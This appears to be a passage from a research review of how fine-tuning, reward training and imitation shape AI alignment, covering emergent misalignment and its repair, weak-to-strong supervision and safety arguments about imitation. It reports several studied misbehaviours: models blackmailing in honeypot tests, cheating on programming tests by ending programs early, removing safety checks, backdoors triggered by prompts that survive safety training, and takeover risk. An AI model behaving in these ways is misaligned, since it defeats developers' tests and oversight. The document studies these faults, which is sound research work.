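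But the same team found behaviour that didn't depend on the surface features it checked. In one test, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client with escalating delusions. Models trained on the demonstrations confirmed the delusions much less often than the baseline. Many of the demonstrations opened by validating the user's feelings, so the researchers removed those and retrained the model. The share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, and it resisted delusions about as well as before. Removing demonstrations that opened with a direct verdict on the user's claim gave a similar result. These changes in style were modest, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

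The honeypot results are better evidence against the style explanation because they are based on what a model did. After training on the advice set, the model in the blackmail scenario listed five options, including raising legitimate concerns, and chose to accept its replacement as a proper decision by the company's leaders. A model writes its reasons before its decision, so a copied habit of starting with other people's interests could be enough to change the decision without any deeper change in the model. The habit would still be useful, but its effect would last only as long as the model kept using it.

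A more serious limitation is that the right choice in every honeypot is to refuse the bait. A model that had learned to decline anything underhand would score perfectly, so a test of judgement should also include cases that call for the opposite choice. OpenAI tested both kinds of case. Its model o1, trained with deliberative alignment, resisted attempts to get harmful answers better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training.

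Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to doubt that demonstrations teach judgement. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, then asked them open-ended questions about values. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Demonstrations of high-quality answers didn't close the gap, which was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this to mean that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. A model that had only memorised a character's opinions would behave like this too. But the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, so the knowledge had some effect on their behaviour. The Google DeepMind team found that knowledge of the traits came before the behaviour. Its early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them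 in conversation.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on agentic misalignment in the scenarios Kutasov and colleagues tested, but they can't rule out others in which it would do harm. They ran their experiments mainly on small and mid-sized models, and they don't fully understand why the methods work.

### When later training disagrees

If a model has learned why an answer is right, a few bad examples shouldn't change its answers much. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They first trained one model on documents about a charter that favours, among other things, crews that have had fewer voyages that year, and another on documents about dispatchers who always maximise profit. Both models then had SFT on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew.

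On new voyages where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a model with over 100 billion parameters. After the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time.

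The 2% figure makes the models seem easier to sway than they were. The motives agreed in the other 98% of assignments, so only the 2% gave any reason to prefer one motive, and all of those assignments favoured the profit motive. In the odds formula, if the charter gives such an assignment probability 0.01 and the profit motive gives it 0.99, three of them are enough to cancel odds of nearly a million to one in favour of the charter. A learner that only fits the data should therefore switch. The result shows that the documents mainly determined which motive the models learned when the demonstrations fit both equally well. This is still a problem for developers, because real training sets contain mistakes, and a mistake on a case where the rules disagree has far more influence than its share of the data suggests.

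After the switch, the charter model praised the charter in conversation about as often as before and still said it preferred following rules to making money. A developer who checked its values by asking about them would not have noticed a change.

The Qwen models showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% did, misconduct returned to the original model's level but was still lower than without the documents.

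Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven deciding clauses out of the assignments, so that only the documents covered them. Their largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents gave plain descriptions of the two clauses instead of worked examples. This is weak generalisation, but it may be an unfairly hard test of judgement. The charter breaks ties by such things as a crew's registry rank, a rule that nobody could work out from understanding fairness. By contrast, a model that understands why blackmail is wrong has a better chance of working out that framing someone is wrong too.

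Reward training after training on documents has given mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four reward training aimed at harmlessness. Those three kept their advantage to the end. In Baines and colleagues' invented world, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when the model learned the assignments through SFT, but by only 8% when it learned them through reward training without written reasoning. When they let the model write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the most profitable crew anyway.

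OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, and a second on documents in which they behave badly. It then trained both to reason about mathematics and code, using SFT and reward training but no safety training. Afterwards the two models differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but hardly differed on average when using tools. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the documents about bad behaviour did better.

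These experiments used different documents, models and rewards, so they don't contradict one another. Kutasov and colleagues used rewards that favoured the same conduct as their documents. In the other two experiments, the rewards neither favoured nor discouraged that conduct, and the effect of the documents shrank or disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

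## Whether a last round of demonstrations can repair bad behaviour

Good training beforehand gives a model only limited protection against a flawed reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used documents, demonstrations and rewards to teach a small reasoning model a set of written rules, then rewarded it for breaking them. Because of the earlier training, the model took longer to learn to answer harmful requests, but it still did, and it also learned to cheat on programming tasks. Reminding it of its rules afterwards didn't bring its refusals back. For a developer who discovers a fault like this late, a final imitation stage is an obvious repair to try.

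Suppose a model trained on users' clicks has learned to tell people what they hope to hear. It tells the ramipril user to stop taking the tablets, and someone with a weak business plan to resign and go ahead. The developer then fine-tunes it on several hundred careful replies about medicines. If both answers come from one general habit of flattery, and the training weakens that habit, the business advice will improve too. But the model could instead become careful about medicines and keep flattering users on other subjects. The developer can't distinguish these outcomes using the SFT loss or a test that only covers medicines.

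### Thirty-five steps of good answers

The most encouraging evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that training on insecure code can cause. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of such code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

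To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, each active on only some kinds of text. They picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million features whose activity had risen after training on bad answers, then turned each one up or down while a model was answering. The feature for morally dubious characters, which they call the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

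Like Marks and colleagues, they think fine-tuning strengthens characters the model had already learned in pretraining. If that is right, repair should be quick, because training on good answers only has to weaken the bad character again.

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code written by a model. After only 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

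Health advice repaired the model less thoroughly than secure code did, though. At the end of this training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good answers from another field mainly suppress the general malice, while good answers from the same field do more to reverse the original training. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

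This fault was also easy to repair. It came from a short round of SFT on a model that had behaved well until then, so the repair only had to undo that recent training. Wang and colleagues didn't test the repair on a model that had learned its bad behaviour from a reward.

### Which good answers work

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared several kinds of repair on the same damaged model. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad medical advice. It then had 107 more steps of SFT on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. Language models graded its answers to 56 questions unrelated to the training, and scored its medical answers from 0 to 100:

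| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Correct answers to the questions in the bad set | 2.4% | 75 |

Training on ordinary chat removed about half of the misalignment, and training on correct medical answers removed nearly all of it. New medical questions worked as well as the ones the model had learned to answer badly. A developer may therefore need to know which subject a model went wrong in, but not which examples caused it. None of the repairs restored the undamaged model's score of 85.5 on medical answers. Epifano didn't test whether the misalignment was gone or only suppressed.

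A language model wrote the correct medical answers. Epifano also tried human-written answers, but mixed them into the bad training data instead of adding them afterwards. Removing a quarter of the bad medical answers left 26.8% of the model's answers misaligned. Replacing them with 1,712 accepted Stack Exchange answers on subjects such as bicycles and pets gave 26.3%, no clear improvement. Using a Gemini model's rewrites of those answers instead lowered the figure to 21.8%, a clear difference from the human versions under two of the three grading models.

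Training GPT-4o on human text also did less harm when GPT-4o had lightly rewritten the text first, but that could be because the model was more familiar with its own wording. Here Gemini rewrote the text for a Qwen model, which comes from a different company. The text's quality is therefore more likely to be part of the explanation, although Gemini's prose may still be more familiar to Qwen than a cyclist's.

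Differences in answer length can also make a repair look better than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. This objection applies less to Epifano's results, because the corrected answers were close in length to the bad ones and the three repair sets had answers of similar length.

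### Good behaviour on ordinary questions

A repaired model may still misbehave when the prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat written by GPT-4.1. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers told it to answer the same questions inside a template that looked like Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, and they made up a substantial share of the answers to two of the eight questions.

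Even after a tenfold increase, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, so the repair had mostly worked. The remaining misalignment is hard to find. At that rate, a developer who knew about the template and read a hundred answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three. A developer who didn't know about the template would be even less likely to find one.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left much more of the bad behaviour in place. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o behaved well on the ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the template. This is some reason to put good demonstrations last instead of relying on them to dilute bad ones.

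In another mixture, the model learned from recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model can reach a low loss on such a mixture by learning to behave badly in some contexts and well in others.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, to test whether safety training would remove the behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke misconduct and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger better,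 which hid the behaviour more effectively. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

Demonstrations without the trigger put little pressure on a model to change what it does when the trigger appears. The result shows only that the behaviour can persist, since the researchers had set out to make it last. A flawed reward won't usually come with a deliberate trigger, but developers often give a particular reward only in one kind of task, such as programming with automatic tests, and the signs of that task could work in much the same way.

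### When the reward taught the fault

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave 103 programming problems with incorrect tests to Llama 3.3 70B, along with hints about how to cheat. For example, the model could pass by ending the program before any test ran. As it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests of general misconduct, including fictional scenarios where it could blackmail somebody or frame a colleague. Its behaviour on these tests did not worsen in runs where it never learned to cheat.

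How far the misalignment spread depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the researchers added a line saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat but didn't become more misaligned elsewhere. When they instead gave it the same message beforehand, in about 56,000 documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and ended up more misaligned than without the documents. This is a reason not to judge a repair by what a model says about its values.

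Jose and Stastny were following up a November 2025 Anthropic study, which found broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat during reward training. After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, such a model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked on its own with tools. The safety training was RLHF, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, so this is not direct evidence about SFT. But a final imitation stage would have the same problem if its prompts left out agentic work.

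OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini suggest that a fault learned from reward can also be harder to notice. When Wang and colleagues rewarded this reasoning model for bad advice or insecure code, it became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. Another model from the same family learned to cheat on real programming tasks, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. It still scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it had changed in other ways. It more often gave confident answers that it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

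If OpenAI had fine-tuned this model on good demonstrations and then run the main test, the model would have scored 0% and looked repaired, but it had already scored 0% before. Looking inside a model may help reveal faults that the test misses. In a GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of the same sort of cheating, the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model, although the main test again gave 0%. The feature also became more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers on the test. A developer could check whether a final imitation stage brings that activity back down, though this would not detect a fault that works through some other feature.

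### When harmless answers do harm

A last round of demonstrations can also damage good behaviour. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this failure from emergent misalignment, in which a model starts behaving badly on harmless questions.

The damage varies greatly with the model and the task. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five models on five harmless tasks, then asked each model 700 harmful questions. Mistral 7B originally gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the questions. This rate rose to 21.3% after the model learned to turn English descriptions into computer commands, but fell to 9.6% when it learned to detect toxic messages instead. The other four models barely changed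 on any of the tasks.

A few bad examples did far more damage. Adding 100 harmful questions with harmful answers to about 77,600 harmless database exercises, or roughly one example in 780, raised Gemma 2B's rate from 4.5% to 51.1%. The researchers chose those examples because they were harmful, and a careful trainer's occasional mistake would be milder. Still, a developer can't rely on the good answers in a final stage to offset a few very bad ones.

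The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request comes closest to the case of a flawed reward followed by human demonstrations. OpenAI used a reward model in that training, and later training on harmless human-written data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to as much as three times that. Good datasets lowered the same model's rate or left it about the same. The human answers dealt with code, mathematics and general questions, and OpenAI hadn't chosen them to correct the fault, so this isn't a fair test of demonstrations written for that purpose. It does show that respectable human answers don't automatically make a model better behaved, even when the model stays coherent.

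Yang and colleagues propose repairing a fine-tuned model without more demonstrations. They compare it with the original model and copy back a small share of the original weights, choosing those that most affect how the model represents harmful requests. They then undo part of the copying to protect what the model has learned since. Across 125 fine-tuned models, this cut the average rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered performance on the new tasks by about 3%. The method needs an earlier version of the model that behaved well. A developer with a flawed reward would usually have a version saved before reward training, but that training would also have changed the model in many useful ways.

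### Damage and repair, five times over

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to answer harmful requests and then tried to make two of them safe again. They compared several forms of SFT with two methods that learn from pairs of answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ORPO. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. ORPO compares the two answers and also imitates the better one.

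ORPO did the most damage, raising the average share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely from 29% to 75%, compared with 59% for the most effective of the lightweight SFT methods. DPO generally repaired the damage best, although it lowered scores on tests of general ability and did less well against damage done by two of the SFT methods.

Zhang and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the data. In their harmful set, the answer to avoid is always much the same short refusal, so the behaviour is simple and easy to teach by imitation. Good behaviour is more varied. A model that copies safe answers may learn their wording instead of what makes them safe, which a comparison with a worse answer helps to show. But they examined the inside of the models only to study the damage, so their explanation of repair is still a guess.

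They also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of damage and repair, using ORPO for both. With each round, the damage became less severe, but the repair also became less complete and the model's general ability declined slightly. In one version, they used the same 390 questions throughout and only swapped the preferred and rejected answers, but repair still didn't return the model to its earlier state.

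ORPO was the only method that had damaged Gemma 2, one of the four models. When the researchers gave safety training to the versions that the other methods had left undamaged, ORPO and two forms of SFT made them less safe. A final stage meant to repair bad behaviour may therefore harm a model that didn't need it.

### Origin, depth and coverage

A repair is more likely to work when the demonstrations cover the situations in which the model misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues got better results from 950 safety examples covering 19 kinds of harm than from 500 examples covering ten. Size alone may explain that difference, but Epifano's repair sets were the same size, and the medical answers still worked far better than ordinary chat. The Anthropic result shows that a repair works less well when the demonstrations leave out a whole kind of task.

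How deeply the bad behaviour is ingrained also matters, though researchers measure this in different ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they were trained on insecure code and found that they mastered the task before they became broadly misaligned. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. A fault that appears only late in a short training run is probably easy to reverse, and stopping earlier would have avoided most of it.

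*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that good behaviour models had learned from their pretraining data persisted after further fine-tuning on about 1.9 million harmless conversations. Equally ingrained bad behaviour might be just as hard to remove.

The origin of a fault is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because the successful repairs described here dealt with faults that came from SFT. Faults from reward training may be easier to remove, since SFT removed most of what reward training had taught in the mathematics experiment by Fu and colleagues, and the loss doesn't depend on whether a learned behaviour is useful or harmful. But their demonstrations covered the same kind of problem as the reward training. Where the two cover different tasks, a bad habit can survive, as the misconduct in agentic tasks did.

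Demonstrating only careful replies about medicines would therefore be too narrow for the model that learned from clicks to flatter users. The developer would need demonstrations on every subject where users had rewarded flattery, including conversations in which the user plainly hopes for the wrong answer. The developer should then test the model on new conversations of that kind, and on some in which it is using tools and nobody has asked for its opinion.

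## Whether a model can do better than the people it imitates

Even if a developer demonstrates good answers on every subject where users had rewarded flattery, the model is still learning from people who make mistakes. In the ramipril example, trainers warn about a swollen tongue only 20% of the time, and a model that matches them exactly will do the same. Under some conditions, imitation provably can't make a model better than its trainers, but real models don't always meet those conditions.

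### Why the average is a ceiling

Suppose a developer sends each question to one of k trainers at random, and π_i(y|x) is the probability that trainer i gives answer y. The target of SFT is then the average of the trainers,

π(y|x) = ( π₁(y|x) + … + π_k(y|x) ) / k

and the model's average score is the average of theirs. If one trainer scores 0.9 and nine others score 0.6, a perfect imitator scores 0.63. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that such an imitator never beats the best trainer.

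If questions are assigned by expertise instead of at random, with a cardiologist answering all those about hearts and a dermatologist all those about skin, a model that copies both will do better overall than either of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. The paper distinguishes it from skill generalisation, where a model combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could, and from skill denoising, where the trainers' errors cancel out.

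### Fifteen trainers and one answer

The proof also assumes that the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always gives its most probable answer can do better.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 15 trainers independently picks the right one 70% of the time. The most common answer is right whenever at least eight of them are, which has probability

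Σ C(15, j) · 0.7^j · 0.3^(15−j), summed over j = 8, …, 15

where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j trainers out of 15. The sum is about 0.95. With 101 trainers it would be above 0.9999.

Now suppose the trainers all learned from the same outdated textbook. Each is right only 10% of the time on the quarter of questions where the textbook is wrong, and 90% of the time on the rest. They still average 70%, but the most common answer is now right only 75% of the time, and adding trainers doesn't help. Where the textbook is wrong, the vote does worse than a single trainer because the majority is almost never right.

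A language model can approximate such a vote through its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours probable tokens. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 gives it 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.9998 at 0.1.

Lowering the temperature works less well when answers are whole sentences, because the temperature applies to one token at a time. Suppose 60% of trainers tell a patient to carry on with a medicine, half of them starting with "Keep" and half with "Carry", while the other 40% start with "Stop". At a temperature near zero, the model will write "Stop" because it is the most common first word, even though most trainers gave the opposite advice. Sampling many complete answers and counting how often each piece of advice appears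 avoids this problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature in chess by training small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They used only games between players rated no higher than a set limit, and gave the models no information about the players' skill. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably those where weak players are likely to blunder but make different mistakes.

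A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less diversity in its training games, which would fit the calculation above. But the models had only 50 million parameters, and a limit on how well such small models can play would produce much the same pattern.

### Judging a summary and writing one

Reward training avoids the ceiling in another way, because its target depends on what people prefer rather than what they write. This helps if people can recognise better answers than they usually write. For example, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to find such a route.

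*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provided the best-known early evidence. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models on short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then applied RLHF, much as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT, using labellers' comparisons of pairs of summaries.

An exact imitator of the Reddit users would win half of its comparisons with them. The best-known SFT model in the study, with about 12 billion parameters, won 43%, even though it generated its summaries at temperature zero and so could have benefited from any voting effect. A reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61%. A reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%, and labellers gave a perfect score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

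Labellers liked longer summaries, and the models had learned to write them. Correcting for length lowered the 70% to 65%, so length explains only part of the advantage. A larger caveat is that the demonstrations came from Reddit users adding a line to their own posts, while the judges were labellers whom OpenAI had trained and monitored. The result shows that training on a reward can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the labellers could recognise better summaries than they could write. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* also acknowledges that, because of the cost, the researchers didn't try spending a similar amount on high-quality demonstrations.

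Training on a reward also improves a model only up to a point. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty too far, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings of the summaries fell. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

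### When the judge is easier to learn

It is still puzzling that a learned reward model should help. It learns only from the human comparisons, and a developer could train the policy on those comparisons directly with DPO. Using the reward model to score new answers adds no new human judgements.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. They then tried both on the Reddit summaries, with the same starting model, comparisons and algorithm. The direct version trained on the human comparisons. The other sampled 25 new summaries for each post, ranked them with a learned reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the second version's summaries by a clear margin.

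Swamy and colleagues examined six explanations. One was that extra samples make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts with samples hardly changed the result. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied data, but the advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single model.

The remaining explanation is that judging summaries takes a simpler function than writing them, and networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Two-stage training first finds a simple judge that fits the comparisons, then looks for a policy that scores well with that judge. Training a policy directly on the comparisons involves searching through many more policies, including some that fit the comparisons but that no simple judge would favor.

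If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which left hardly any writing to do, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They then returned to full summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a human summary's words appear in the same order in the model's summary, and the advantage vanished. A judge has to know the human summary to compute this score, and anyone who knows it can write it out.

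The ROUGE-L result matters for imitation because that score rewards resemblance to a person's answer, and judging by resemblance is no longer easier than writing the answer. Swamy and colleagues say their argument carries over to SFT, although their experiments used only comparisons. They also predict that the advantage of using a reward would vanish with unlimited data, since enough examples would show what to write in every situation. But unlimited demonstrations from mediocre trainers would only teach a model to match their mediocre answers more closely. A reward can therefore help SFT by setting a higher standard than the demonstrations do, as well as by making the target easier to learn.

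Judging answers may have less of an advantage over writing them for medical advice than for summaries. A labeller who doesn't know that a swollen tongue is an emergency can't write the warning, and probably won't notice when someone else's answer leaves it out.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model may also have learned the right answer in pretraining, in which case the trainer only has to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

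They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct ones. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered is

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only reproduces its supervisor's answers would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

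On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered between a quarter and a half of the gap, depending on the pair of models and how the researchers summarised results across tasks. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. On predicting human preferences, which is the job of ChatGPT's reward models and the closest of these tasks to training an assistant, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

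Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, agreeing with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the examples was over. With unlimited data, a student trained only to imitate would eventually reproduce every mistake. Yet larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's errors follow no pattern that a large model can easily learn.

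Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. When the size gap was largest, this term raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or even hurt performance on some tasks, and it works only if the student's first guess is usually better than the label.

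These experiments used short labels, whereas a trainer's reply about ramipril contains much more to copy. The researchers also point out that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. A language model is trained to predict an enormous amount of text by people, including their mistakes. The same text also contains many correct answers, so eliciting human-level knowledge from GPT-4 may be easier than eliciting knowledge that no person has.

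Later work has mostly supported the view that the kind of error matters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. They found that students gained more where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's, and that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. Models acting as judges also tend to favor models similar to themselves. One Qwen model rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

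The theory is consistent with this. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confidently wrong labels are especially damaging when the test data differ from the training data, and students still generally perform worse than models trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that copying weaker models directly pulls a student towards their level, and proposes copying the difference between a stronger and a weaker teacher instead.

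In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Nine Claude agents, working for a combined 800 hours, found a method that recovered 97%. The same method recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in programming.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which requires knowing the correct answers. People supervising a model on questions they can't answer wouldn't have that feedback. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the agents had exploited features of the particular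 models and data. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified that entry, though its way of beating a weak teacher was simply to take a vote among answers with independent errors.

### Whether imitation keeps a model safe

A limit on how far a model can surpass the people it imitates might be an advantage if the worry is what a very capable model could do. Paul Christiano, who led the summarisation project at OpenAI, sets out this argument in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A system that predicts what its user would do and then does it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would.

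In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that can hand control back to the person it is learning from. They prove an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, and the imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. Ordinary SFT offers no such guarantee because the model can't ask a person to take over.

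Christiano nonetheless rejects pure imitation, because a machine often can't do a task the way a person does. In the essay's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never takes ten seconds, so a robot that ever stacks the blocks has an infinite reverse KL divergence from the person. A robot that always knocks them over has a divergence of −log 0.05, or about 3 nats, which makes it the best imitator by this measure.

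A language model would have the robot's problem if it could solve a task only by writing out steps that its trainers do in their heads. If it learned to copy their short answers, its own answers would be short and fluent but wrong. Christiano's fallback is to have a rater score how well each attempt achieves what the person intended. This lets the robot work slowly, but it also brings back the risks of training on a score.

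Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the opposite worry, that imitation might work too well. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that learns to predict them should learn to plan, though probably not exactly as people do. A baker who wants to sell more bread thinks about the next few months and is satisfied at some point. A network could learn the goal and the planning but miss those limits, giving it reasons to seek resources and influence that no baker would pursue. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is and allowed that small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless.

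In reply, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that unlimited planning is a very poor description of people. They write that "no human has ever gained total control over humanity", so a model that tried would be easy to tell apart from a person, and the SFT loss penalises that kind of difference. If a small change would make the network's planner more human, training should find it. They also answer a related argument, that a network able to simulate planning contains a planner that could act for itself. They reply that the simulated plan is only an intermediate result in a calculation, and nothing in the network carries it out.

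A harder case is a network that imitates people during training only so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that a component that always decides to imitate doesn't make the imitation more accurate, so training will tend to overwrite it. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive. A network might also learn to plan before it learns how people limit their planning, in which case its safety would depend on how far training had gone.

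The case for imitating people is strongest for situations like those in the demonstrations. There are no demonstrations of how a person would behave with abilities that no person has had. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on the same question, several readers worried that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, in which case a perfect copy of them wouldn't be either.

The argument also applies only to models trained purely by imitation, and most assistants have had reward training as well. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an imitator of trusted people, doesn't reliably extend the protection to these assistants when the imitator is itself a learned model. Suppose trusted people would never give a certain harmful answer. The penalty for giving it would be infinite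 if it were measured against those people. A learned imitator can't completely rule the answer out and might assign it a probability of one in a million, which makes the penalty 13.8β. With β at 0.05, that is only 0.69. If the flawed reward is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for everything else, the policy scores higher by always giving the harmful answer than by never giving it.

When imitation follows reward training, the model may keep some of what it learned from rewards. The safety argument for a pure imitator therefore doesn't carry over to it.

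### What is true and what a trainer would say

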